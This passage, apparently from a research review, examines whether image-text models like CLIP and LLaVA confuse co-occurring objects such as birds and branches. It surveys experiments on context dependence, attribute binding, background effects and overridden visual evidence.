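PMI(a, b) = ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ].

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain the word *a*, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. PMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Qu and Xie calculated PMI for pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, using the 21,718 words that appeared more than 10,000 times. They found that CLIP is better at recognising things in high-PMI pairs.

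Suppose the invented collection of 1,000 pictures is part of a larger one of 100,000, where none of the other pictures has a bird or a branch. For simplicity, this example assumes that captions name everything visible. Birds are then in 0.95% of the pictures, branches in 0.905%, and both in 0.9%. If the two were independent, they would appear together in only about 0.0086% of the pictures. The actual share is about 105 times as high, so the PMI is ln 105, or about 4.65.

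PMI is a poor guide to how many bare branches a collection contains. Adding the 300 extra bare branches to the larger collection raises their number from 5 to 305, but lowers the PMI only from 4.65 to 4.37. For the original 1,000 pictures alone, the PMI is just 0.05, because nearly every picture has a bird. PMI can show that two things tend to go together, but to find out whether a model has any examples of one without the other, researchers have to count those examples separately.

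### An experiment with coloured digits

To find out how captions affect learning, researchers need to change the captions and train new models, which is very expensive with web data. In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) did this with artificial pictures of digits on a black three-by-three grid. The digits differ in six attributes, including colour, size and rotation, and each picture has a caption such as "small yellow 7 and large blue 4".

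The researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch and varied four properties of the data:

- the share of pictures with two digits instead of one
- the share of two-digit pictures whose captions mention both digits
- the average number of attributes that a caption gives for each digit
- *saliency bias*, which they imitated by placing one digit in the centre of some pictures and always mentioning that digit, and mentioning it first.

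To set a realistic baseline, the researchers examined 100 web pictures and their captions from an existing collection. More than 90 of the pictures had at least one object that stood out. The researchers then compared these realistic settings with those that had worked best in their experiments. In the ideal data, every picture had two digits, every caption mentioned both, captions gave an average of 3.5 attributes per digit, and there was no saliency bias.

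The test gave a model a picture and two captions, one correct and the other with a single attribute swapped between the digits. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers left out cases where the model couldn't recognise the attribute, so that errors would reflect poor binding, meaning a failure to match attributes to the right digits. Each figure below is the percentage of correct choices. The large setup used batches of 256 pairs and embeddings of 256 numbers, and the small one used batches of 16 and embeddings of 32.

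| Data and setup | Colour | Size | Fracture | Rotation | Swelling | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, small | 50.5 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 50.9 | 53.3 | 50.1 |
| Realistic, large | 54.7 | 65.5 | 50.1 | 74.0 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| Ideal, small | 94.7 | 91.3 | 61.9 | 92.4 | 66.4 | 90.0 |
| Ideal, large | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.4 |

With realistic data, the small models did little better than guessing. Gurung and colleagues conclude that larger batches and larger models don't solve the problem. Scaling up raised accuracy to 74.0% for rotation and 65.5% for size, but hardly helped with the other four attributes. Changing the data had a much bigger effect, even with the small models. Training on deliberately confusing captions also helped less than training on ideal data.

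Accuracy improved steadily as more pictures contained two digits. It also improved as more captions mentioned both digits, although this effect was weaker in larger models with larger batches. As the average number of attributes per digit increased, accuracy rose until about 3.5 and then fell. Gurung and colleagues suspect that very detailed captions make matching too easy. If a caption lists enough attributes, the model can identify its picture from a bag of words, without learning which digit each attribute belongs to.

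They explain a surprising result for colour in the same way. The models recognised colours easily but often connected them to the wrong digit. Colour had seven possible values, more than any other attribute, so knowing which colours were in a picture usually helped a lot to identify it.

Saliency bias lowered accuracy the most at realistic levels. Even a little bias had an effect, and accuracy was very low when more than three-quarters of the pictures had a salient digit. This result is the study's closest match to the bird and branch example. If captions nearly always describe the bird, a model can match most of them without learning anything about the branch.

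The experiment still tests a different mistake. A model can connect "yellow" to the wrong digit and still recognise both digits, whereas a model that makes the interchange error can't tell two kinds of object apart. The researchers also didn't make any digit always appear with one particular other digit. The four properties had similar effects on familiar combinations of digit and attribute and on combinations missing from the training data. Gurung and colleagues expect the same relationships in real data but didn't test this because labelling enough real pictures would cost too much.

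### Is CLIP's geometry to blame?

Kang and colleagues argue that no model can meet every reasonable requirement at once if it represents each picture and each caption by a single embedding and compares them as CLIP does. If they are right, better data alone could not fix CLIP.

Their argument starts with pictures of two objects. Such a picture should score highly with the names of both objects and poorly with all other names. Kang and colleagues show that the best place for its embedding is halfway between the embeddings of the two objects, which means adding them together and scaling the result to a length of 1. They then treat a property as a small addition to the embedding of its object. A red car is roughly "car" plus a little "red", and a black ball is roughly "ball" plus a little "black". Together they give

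car + ball + a little red + a little black.

A black car and a red ball give the same sum as a red car and a black ball, so the model can't tell the two pictures apart. Kang and colleagues argue that positions and negation lead to similar contradictions. They conclude that retraining can't fix CLIP, and they propose comparing every part of the picture with every word of the caption instead.

Lo disputes that this is a general limit, showing that the basic requirements can all be met at once. Any proof of impossibility must therefore rely on additional assumptions. Kang and colleagues make one in the first step of their argument, where they choose the embedding that makes the difference in score between present and absent objects as large as possible. The basic requirement is only that present objects score higher. A model could keep the two pictures apart by using an embedding with a slightly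 smaller difference.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes are close to sums of the embeddings of single objects, much as Kang and colleagues describe. But when they trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes, the models learned to bind properties to objects, even in combinations they had not seen, provided the training data covered enough other combinations. These models combined properties and objects in a way closer to multiplication than addition.

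An example shows why multiplication helps. Suppose red is 2, black is 3, car is 5 and ball is 7. If the model only adds these numbers, a red car and a black ball give 2 + 5 + 3 + 7 = 17, and so do a black car and a red ball. If it multiplies each colour by its object before adding, the first scene gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31 and the second gives 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29. The scenes now have different values, even though each is still represented by a single number.

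Geometry is an even weaker explanation for confusing a bird with a branch. In the sums that Kang and colleagues describe, the two objects have separate embeddings. If a bird is (1, 0) and a branch is (0, 1), a picture of both lies halfway between them and scores the same for both words. A bare branch at (0, 1) scores 1 for "branch" and 0 for "bird". So the geometric argument might explain why a model mixes up the colours of a bird and a branch, but it doesn't explain why the model would confuse the objects themselves.

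### When a gap does little harm

A model doesn't need to see every combination. Suppose that embeddings are sums, and that the model has seen birds on branches, birds on lawns and lawns without birds. It could work out the missing picture from the other three:

bare branch = (branch with bird) − (lawn with bird) + (lawn without bird).

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that if a model represents combinations as sums of their parts, seeing each part in just two combinations is enough for it to recognise all the others. They also trained image classifiers on objects with two labelled properties, such as shape and colour, and left out some of the combinations. The models learned to represent combinations additively only when the training data was highly varied. Models that had seen a limited variety of combinations relied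 on spurious correlations.

Real collections have many gaps. The same researchers found that most of the noun-adjective pairs they checked never occurred in LAION-400M, including plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". Many of these gaps seem to do little damage. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on photographs of objects that had never appeared together in their training data. The models found the right photograph for a caption about as often as they did for familiar combinations, though they were slightly worse at finding the right caption for a photograph. Their success depended mainly on how often each object had appeared in the training data.

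This finding is limited evidence about the bare branch for two reasons. First, Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present only if the caption named it and an image-recognition program also found it, so two objects that often appeared in the same picture would count as never occurring together if captions named only one of them. Second, the models had already learned the objects separately and had to recognise them together. With the bare branch, the model has mostly seen the two things together and has to recognise one of them alone, which could be much harder.

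Kamath and colleagues argue that gaps are mostly harmless for colours. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from any black object and apply it to others. It can then handle a phrase such as "yellow banana", even though reporting bias makes it rare. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in the text of Google Books. Kamath and colleagues point out that "before a game" and "before an exam", by contrast, describe scenes with little in common, so a model can't learn what "before" looks like in the same way.

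The evidence for colours is good but incomplete. Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours, then tried to predict the answers from what various models had learned. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, predictions based on CLIP reached 63.9, compared with 54.0 for GPT-2 and 54.9 for RoBERTa, two language models trained only on text. Training with pictures therefore reduced the effect of reporting bias but did not remove it. The prompts were phrases such as "a photo of an apple", so the test measured what CLIP's text encoder had learned about objects, not whether CLIP can recognise a yellow banana in a picture.

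A branch should be easy to recombine in the same way, because it looks much the same with or without a bird on it. If the training images also show branches with squirrels, snow and blossom, and enough captions mention the branches, a model can learn the word "branch" from many different examples. The risk of merging the two concepts is greatest for close-ups, if birds are the only thing that regularly appears on the branches in them.

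## Do image-text matching models make this error when tested?

Tests of CLIP and related models have repeatedly found context dependence, and some have found false detection. No known test has found a matching model that swaps the names of two objects, but few tests could have detected this, because most show the model a picture that contains the right object and count how often it picks the right name.

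### Unusual companions

Qu and Xie tested whether CLIP recognises an object less well beside something that rarely shares a caption with it. They sampled 200,000 pairs of words from LAION-400M's captions, covering the whole range of PMI and including some pairs that never occurred in the same caption. In each pair, one word names a type of object from ImageNet and the other, the accessory, does not. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption and an image generator turned it into a picture. One caption describes a marksman whose vintage rifle has a blueberry muffin perched on it. Qu and Xie call this collection GenPairs.

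A version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M then had to name the ImageNet object in each picture. CLIP was right more often when the pair's PMI was higher. The linear correlation was 0.97, and accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. When Qu and Xie averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in a caption, the correlation rose to 0.99 and the gap to 18 points. CLIP's answer for a single picture is either right or wrong, so correlations this high must describe averages over many pictures, and PMI predicts the result for any one picture much less well.

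The image generator could account for part of the gap. It also learned from existing pictures, so it may draw a muffin on a rifle less convincingly than a muffin on a plate. Qu and Xie thought the pictures looked realistic, but they list as a limitation that the generator may handle uncommon combinations poorly.

Their second experiment, ImageNet-Paste, largely avoids this problem by using real photographs of the ImageNet objects. The researchers pasted a generated picture of an accessory at a random place in each photograph, at no more than 10% of the photograph's size. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was weaker, at 0.75, and the gap was 10 points. Pasted pictures look odd whether the companion is common or rare, so the pasting alone can't explain the gap. The experiment doesn't show whether rare companions confuse CLIP or common ones help it.

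Both experiments are good evidence of context dependence, but they can't show whether CLIP mistakes one object for the other, such as a rifle for a muffin, because the ImageNet object is in every picture and the accessory's name is not among the labels. Qu and Xie also measured co-occurrence in captions, which often leave out background objects such as the branch a bird is sitting on. Birds and branches can therefore appear together often in pictures without having a high PMI. The correlation persisted in larger CLIP models and in LLaVA, and fine-tuning on edited pictures removed most of the gap only for pictures edited in the same way.

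Some accompanying objects affect accuracy much more than the averages suggest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) looked for objects that influence how an early version of CLIP labels ImageNet pictures. The model's accuracy on baby pacifiers differed by 62.1 points depending on whether a baby was present, and it tended to confuse pacifiers with water bottles. The difference was 45.2 points for can openers with and without a can, but only 8.4 points for pencil sharpeners with and without a pencil. These are the most prominent cases the study found, so they don't show what is typical.

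### Unusual backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, the best-known test of backgrounds and the source of the earlier figures for vultures against sky and trees. The researchers collected between 300 and 800 recent iNaturalist photographs of each animal, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP model on each combination of animal and background, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible labels. They kept an animal if accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, and called the background with the highest accuracy "easy" and the one with the lowest "hard". The final dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

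The model recognised polar bears 97.62% of the time on snow and 70.91% on grass. Its accuracy for black swans was 93.63% on water and 68.87% on land, and for dung beetles it was 56.92% on earth and 17.02% on a person's hand.

Choosing the backgrounds by the model's own results exaggerates the gap for that model. Across all the animals, its accuracy was 30.2 points lower on the hard photographs. But Wang and colleagues also tested 20 other CLIP models that they had not used to choose the backgrounds, and those models' accuracy was 9.4 to 24.2 points lower on the hard photographs.

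A lower score on unusual backgrounds doesn't prove that the background caused the errors. A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, so its shape is different too. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi used flamingos as an example in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which challenged CounterAnimal and argued that pose, size in the frame and confusion between similar species cause many of the errors.

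To find out which part of a picture CLIP relies on, Agarwal and colleagues developed a method that hides one region at a time. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small square patches and gives each patch its own embedding. The method sorts the patches into seven groups with similar embeddings, so that one group might cover a bird's body and another the water around it. It then prevents the encoder from using one group and measures how far the picture's score for a label drops:

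drop for group *k* = score of the whole picture − score without group *k*.

The groups with the largest drops contributed most to the score. Whenever CLIP gave a wrong label, the researchers applied this method to that label and compared the important regions with an automatically drawn outline of the animal. They counted the error as background-driven if those regions were mostly outside the outline. For the remaining errors, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the right and wrong labels referred to things that look alike.

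The CLIP model in the study mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones, so these errors affected about 2.0% of all the easy photographs and 3.4% of all the hard ones. That increase of 1.4 points accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the two groups. Over the whole collection, 60.4% of the errors were confusions between similar-looking things, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

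However, this method probably misses much of the context dependence. Suppose a vulture's own appearance gives the label "vulture" a score of 0.28 and the label "grouse" 0.29, and that a sky background adds 0.03 to "vulture" while a tree adds nothing to either. The model then labels the bird correctly against the sky, by 0.31 to 0.29, but calls it a grouse against a tree, by 0.29 to 0.28. The change of background caused the error, but the method would not count it as background-driven because the score for "grouse" depends entirely on the bird. The method can detect a background that favors the wrong label more easily than the absence of one that favors the right label.

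Agarwal and colleagues' own dataset, COVAR, tests this more directly because it changes the background and keeps the object. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 settings, such as a living room, a desert and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. The editing itself may have caused some of that drop, although 41 people who compared edited pictures with the originals rated how well the object was preserved at an average of 4.86 out of 5. The edited pictures also produced more background-driven errors, which made up 15.6% of the total.

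The effect ranged from almost no drop in accuracy for chimpanzees and warplanes to a drop of more than 50 points for slugs and the water ouzel, a small bird that lives beside streams. The researchers found that CLIP correctly named the water ouzel in one ordinary photograph by relying on the water around it. The reply to CounterAnimal therefore corrects the size of the background effect in that test, but also contains some of the strongest evidence that the effect exists.

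Other tests with birds show an effect in the same direction but differ on its size. They use Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP correctly labelled waterbirds 88.3% of the time on water and 70.1% on land. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports a much larger drop for CLIP, from 92.0% to 50.7%, which is hardly better than guessing between two labels. The studies may have used different versions of CLIP or different wording for the labels. Because every picture contains a bird, Waterbirds can show that the background affects which kind of bird CLIP reports, but not whether a background with no bird makes it report one.

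### The companion without the object

Testing for false detection requires pictures that contain the companion but not the object. *Concept Regions Matter* offers some indirect evidence. Its supplementary material lists CLIP's most frequent labels for some of the backgrounds in COVAR. For railway tracks, they were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". Only one of the 33 classes, the electric locomotive, is a train, so CLIP must often have labelled a picture as a train when it was supposed to show something else. In one example, CLIP gave the label "freight car" to a picture of a small African elephant beside a railway track. The correct label was always available, so a missing option can't explain these errors. But an image-editing model drew the backgrounds, and it may sometimes have added a train to the track.

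One of COVAR's 20 backgrounds, "tree branches in a leafy forest", would be the most interesting for the bird example, but the published list of labels does not include it. Even if it did, we could not use the list to learn what CLIP does with a branch alone, because every picture contains one of the 33 objects.

The hummingbird feeder is a clearer case, though it comes from older image classifiers. These had in effect learned that either a hummingbird or a feeder means "hummingbird", much like the earlier rule "bird or branch means bird". According to *Spurious Features Everywhere*, the feeder was plainly visible in just 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. An accompanying object therefore doesn't have to be in most pictures of a class to cause false detections.

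CLIP seems less prone to this error than a simple classifier. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP models on pictures that contain a misleading feature but not the real object. Fifty of these features were already known from the hummingbird study. The test measured how often a picture of the real object scores higher for the object's name than a misleading picture does. A result of 1 means the real object always scores higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, which label pictures by adding up weighted features.

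The same study found that CLIP had more trouble with words than the classifiers did. Its list of more than 220 failures includes labels with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, and compound names such as "Egyptian cat". *DiG-IN* (2023) gives similar examples, in which CLIP labelled a waffle "waffle iron" and a metal spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". The waffle error could be a false detection that arises because waffles and waffle irons often appear together, but the label also contains the word "waffle", and a model that treats a label as a bag of words would score it higher for that reason alone. A test with birds and branches avoids this problem because neither name contains the other.

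In an informal test, AI Weirdness gave CLIP a photograph of sheep grazing in Scotland and five possible captions. CLIP's rating for "sheep" fell sharply after the sheep were removed from the photograph, which is some evidence against false detection.

| Caption | With sheep | Sheep erased |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 83% | 6% |
| Mountains | 15% | 89% |
| Grass | 2% | 4% |
| Forest | 0% | 1% |
| Giraffe | 0% | 0% |

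Erasing the sheep cut CLIP's rating for "sheep" from about 5.5 times its rating for "mountains" to about a fifteenth of it, so CLIP did not treat a hillside as equivalent to sheep. This ratio is more informative than the "sheep" rating alone. The ratings always add up to 100%, so a caption's rating can fall simply because another caption fits better, but the ratio between two captions doesn't depend on the others.

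CLIP still scored "sheep" higher than "grass" for the edited photograph, which showed a grassy hillside with no sheep. Without "mountains" on the list, the ratings would have been about 55% for sheep, 36% for grass and 9% for forest, so CLIP would have wrongly chosen "sheep". Reporting bias may explain this, since people who photograph sheep on grass rarely mention the grass. Imperfect editing could also have left traces of the sheep in the picture. One edited photograph isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

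### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

In tests of matching models, the purple lemon mentioned earlier is still the closest example of interchange. *When are Lemons Purple?* calls the mistake *concept association bias*. The researchers took photographs of 13 kinds of fruit and vegetables on white backgrounds and combined them into 494 pictures, each showing two different kinds side by side. They gave CLIP the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is [mask]" and had it choose red, yellow, purple, green or orange for the missing word.

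CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time when the picture showed a single fruit or vegetable. When the picture showed two, CLIP was right only 1.1% of the time and chose the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. Random guessing among five colours would be right 20% of the time, so CLIP was making a consistent mistake and not just failing to recognise colours. Changing the objects' size and arrangement made little difference.

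The researchers explain the error by treating both the picture and the sentence as bags of concepts, in which case "purple lemon" fits the whole picture better. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and, because lemons are usually yellow, for most of the yellow. Adding "yellow" therefore contributes little, while "purple" covers much of what is left in the picture.

If this explanation is right, the bias should disappear when the colours are unnatural. In a picture of a red lemon beside a green eggplant, for example, neither object's name is associated with its colour. The researchers generated such pictures and found that CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time, so it was choosing between the two almost at random. The association between "eggplant" and "purple" explains why CLIP chooses the wrong colour more often with naturally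 coloured fruit, but even without that association, CLIP can't reliably connect a colour to the right object.

Besides colour, the bias also appeared when CLIP had to choose which part belongs to an object, such as leaves for a plant or a tail for a cat. It tended to be smaller for more weakly associated words, although the results were noisy. The researchers examined 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions about ordinary photographs and attributed about half to this bias. For example, CLIP called a banana black in a picture that also contained black-and-white portraits.

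The way a model compares pictures with text seems to matter. The researchers ran the fruit and vegetable test on several other models.

| Model and method | One object: right colour | Two objects: right colour | Two objects: other object's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, separate embeddings | 92.9% | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| BLIP, separate embeddings | 84.6% | 8.6% | 87.9% |
| BLIP, picture and text together | 92.5% | 12.3% | 84.1% |
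| BLIP-2, separate embeddings | 84.4% | 13.8% | 84.0% |
| BLIP-2, picture and text together | 92.5% | 33.0% | 62.7% |
| OFA, writes its answer | 87.9% | 85.5% | 7.8% |

BLIP and BLIP-2 can either compare separate embeddings of the image and text, as CLIP does, or process the two together. Processing them together reduced the bias, and the reduction was larger in BLIP-2. OFA, which was trained only to produce text, showed very little bias. These models also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't prove that the method of comparison causes the difference.

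Asked for the colour of a branch with a cardinal on it, CLIP might well choose red, but swapping colours within a scene still isn't the interchange error. The explanation even gives a reason to expect no error with a bare branch, since the word "branch" covers everything important in the picture and leaves nothing for "bird" to describe.

### A test with birds and branches

No known experiment has tested whether a matching model reports birds in photographs of bare branches. Cho's lecture notes, *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), present the case of a bird and a branch as a thought experiment.

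The test would be easy to run with a fixed camera, which could photograph a bird on a branch and then the same branch after the bird has left. The light and focus would match, and nobody would need to edit out the bird. A second camera, aimed at a fence post, could supply pictures of birds without branches and pictures with neither. The photographs should be new, so that no model could have trained on them.

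A matching model gives scores rather than yes-or-no answers, so the researchers would need a threshold. They could choose the score for "a photo of a bird" that 95% of the pictures with birds exceed, and count any higher score as a "yes". They could then apply the earlier formulas for false detection and context dependence, using the fence post pictures as the ones without a branch.

With 400 pictures in each group, a rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a sizeable effect.

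To test whether the model confuses birds with tree branches, researchers could show it pictures that contain only one of them and have it choose between "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a tree branch." The second caption includes "tree" because "branch" could also mean a bank branch.

| Bare branch: chooses "branch" | Bird on post: chooses "bird" | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | Nearly always | The model separates the two |
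| Rarely | Nearly always | It favours "bird", as in false detection |
| Nearly always | Rarely | It favours "branch" |
| About half the time | About half the time | Possible interchange |

The last result would count as interchange only if both names also scored well above unrelated ones, such as "a photo of a car". Otherwise the model might recognise neither thing.

The bird's size in the picture may also affect the score. *CLIP Under the Microscope* compared pictures of two everyday objects, one larger than the other, with pictures of single objects. For one of OpenAI's CLIP models, the closest match was the larger object 86.9% of the time. A small bird on a thick branch might therefore score poorly for "bird" even if the model can tell birds from branches. The same study found that CLIP's text encoder gives more weight to the object a caption names first, so it makes sense to begin with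 captions that name only one thing.

Longer captions could provide a second check. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) describes using GPT-4 to add absent objects to correct captions, then testing whether CLIP still prefers the correct versions. For a photo of a bare branch, the correct caption could be "a branch against a grey sky" and the false one "a bird on a branch against a grey sky". A third caption with a squirrel in place of the bird would show whether the model prefers captions with birds in particular or with any animal that might sit on a branch.

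These measurements would show whether the error exists, but not whether missing photographs cause it. To test this, researchers could train two small CLIP models on the same open data, adding several thousand captioned pictures of bare branches for one and the same number of unrelated captioned pictures for the other. If the first model made far fewer false detections, the gap in the data would be the likely cause.

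## Do models that answer questions about images make it too?

Question-answering models also do worse when familiar things appear in unusual combinations, and they sometimes describe things that are not in the picture. Some of these errors can come from the image encoder. The language model that writes the answer can also contribute, because its own learned associations can outweigh what the encoder has detected.

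### From the image encoder to the answer

Developers usually leave the borrowed image encoder unchanged and, as Qu and Xie explain, train the projector and the language model on conversations and questions about pictures. This training can't recover a detail that the encoder has lost. If pictures of a bare branch and the same branch with a bird on it produced identical features, the language model would have no basis for answering questions about them differently.

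Models like LLaVA use CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so they don't inherit some of CLIP's errors. In the earlier example, the text embeddings for "bird" and "branch" were almost identical, but the image embeddings remained distinct, so a question-answering model could still learn to tell the pictures apart.

The language model can cause an error even when the encoder has done its job. Its training text describes many birds in trees, so it may favour the answer "bird" before it uses any detail of the picture. Odds are a simple way to show how expectation and evidence combine:

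odds of a bird, given the picture = odds expected beforehand × P(features | bird) / P(features | no bird).

Suppose a model is asked whether there is a bird on a certain branch, and the expected odds are 4 to 1 in favour. The branch is bare, and the encoder's features are nine times as likely without a bird as with one. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, so the model answers "no". If a less precise encoder produced features that were only twice as likely without a bird, the odds would be 4 to 2, a probability of 67%, and the model would answer "yes".

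Real models don't calculate this explicitly, but the example shows why a wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which component is at fault. Either a better encoder or a weaker expectation would have prevented the mistake.

### Unusual combinations in LLaVA

Qu and Xie tested whether rare combinations affect LLaVA-1.5, a question-answering model from 2023. The public version uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder, whose training data is secret, so they trained a second version with a CLIP encoder that had learned from LAION-400M. This let them compare the model's answers with the PMI of words in the encoder's training captions.

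Qu and Xie used two standard sets of questions. VQAv2 covers objects, numbers and positions, while TextVQA requires a model to read writing in the picture. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all pairs of words in the question and its correct answer. For example, if the question is "Who is wearing glasses?" and the answer is "woman", the words are "wear", "glasses" and "woman". As before, the gap is the difference in accuracy between the top and bottom 5% of PMI values.

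| Questions | Encoder | Correlation of PMI with accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | LAION-400M | 0.70 | 15 points |
| TextVQA | OpenAI | 0.76 | 10 points |
| VQAv2, open-ended | LAION-400M | 0.62 | 15 points |
| VQAv2, open-ended | OpenAI | 0.73 | 13 points |
| VQAv2, yes or no | LAION-400M | 0.80 | 4 points |

LLaVA is less accurate when the question and answer combine words that rarely appear in the same caption, much as CLIP was with the GenPairs pictures. Qu and Xie conclude that the encoder's biases persist even though LLaVA adds a language model and further training.

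However, the correlation doesn't prove that the encoder is responsible. Because the PMI includes the answer, it also reflects how easy the answer is to guess. Asked "What is the bird sitting on?" without seeing the picture, someone would probably guess "a branch" and would be very unlikely to guess "a typewriter". A language model can guess the same way, so its accuracy could rise with PMI even if the encoder handled every combination equally well.

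The results with OpenAI's encoder fit this explanation too. LAION's PMI predicted that version's accuracy about as well as the other's, although OpenAI's encoder was trained on different data. Qu and Xie suggest that large web collections have similar gaps, which is plausible. But both versions of LLaVA also have the same design and the same kind of language model, whose learned associations don't depend on the encoder. Asking the questions again without the pictures would help separate the two explanations.

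### Does LLaVA answer "Yes" too readily?

When asked whether there is a bird in a picture of a bare branch, a model makes a false detection if it answers "yes". Qu and Xie found that LLaVA answered "Yes" more often when the words in the question, excluding the answer, had a higher PMI, with a correlation of 0.77. They interpret this as a bias towards "Yes", whatever the picture shows.

This interpretation goes further than the measurement, which covered only questions whose right answer was "yes". Two models could each receive 100 pictures of a bird on a branch and 100 of a bare branch. Both might correctly answer "yes" for 95 of the pictures with birds, while for the bare branches one answers "yes" 5 times and the other 60 times. The second model has a serious problem with false detection, but a test using only the pictures with birds would give both models the same score. LLaVA may just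 be better at recognising familiar combinations, which would be context dependence and not false detection.

The 4-point gap for all yes-or-no questions doesn't settle the question either. A tendency to answer "yes" would raise accuracy when "yes" is correct and lower it when "no" is correct, so the two effects could partly cancel out. Settling it would require knowing how often LLaVA wrongly answers "yes" at each level of PMI.

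Pictures with something missing provide more direct evidence. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment by Ye-Bin and colleagues (2024), who removed common objects from scenes and asked models yes-or-no questions about those objects. The models often answered as if the objects were still there. This resembles the bare branch example, although an edited picture can retain traces of the missing object.

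### Birds with three legs

Vo and colleagues tested models on pictures that contradict well-known facts. They had one AI model list 100 common animals and another draw each animal from the side, then add a leg. After discarding unclear pictures, they were left with 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They showed every picture at three sizes to five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They asked the models to count the legs, using two wordings of the question for each picture.

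All five models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. With the altered animals, their average accuracy was 2.50% for mammals and 1.01% for birds. For birds, that works out to seven correct answers out of 690, all from GPT-4.1. Across both groups, 94.14% of the answers gave the animal's usual number of legs.

People could easily see the extra legs. Volunteers who saw each picture for two seconds answered correctly 93.75% of the time for the altered animals. When the pictures were shown for only a fifth of a second, accuracy fell to 50%, and 34.44% of the answers gave the usual number of legs. So people who get only a glimpse also rely on what they expect, though much less than these models do. Direct comparison didn't help the models. When Vo and colleagues put the ordinary and altered versions of an animal side by side and asked whether they had the same number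 of legs, the models correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time.

The study also included grids of shapes and altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. Average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture was 17.05%. Removing the backgrounds raised it to 38.14% and reduced the share of answers that matched the expected mistake from 75.70% to 35.12%.

That improvement is an average across all seven kinds of picture, so it doesn't show how much removing the background helped with birds. "Background" is also unusually broad here. For a logo, it includes the surrounding shoe or car. For animals, the researchers also cropped the picture, apparently to focus on the legs, which would remove part of the body. The expected answer may therefore depend on anything that identifies the familiar subject, including parts of the subject.

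The models could not have memorised these grids. In each grid, the number of shapes per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell. The models counted the shapes in that cell correctly 22.44% of the time and gave the number that fitted the pattern 43.45% of the time. The rest of the picture can therefore strongly bias a model's answer, even without outside knowledge.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. For o3, o4-mini and the newer Grok-4, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to about 40%, then declined. This is only a correlation, since the models determine how long to reason and may reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them. o3 gave 36.1% of its answers without any reasoning.

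In a separate test, o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging pictures. It used them for 39.56% of the questions about animals, but only 8.33% of its answers to those questions were right.

### Where does the extra leg get lost?

To find out whether the image encoder or the language model caused the errors, Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model that combines the SigLIP encoder with a language model. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the numbers inside the model at each of three stages of processing. They did the same for pictures of four or five rectangles. Random guessing would be right half the time.

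| Source of the answer | Accuracy on legs | Accuracy on rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, image encoder's features | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Classifier, features after the projector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Classifier, language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The full model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The encoder's features contained enough information to classify nearly all the animals, and most of it remained in the last layer of the language model. Yet the model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge.

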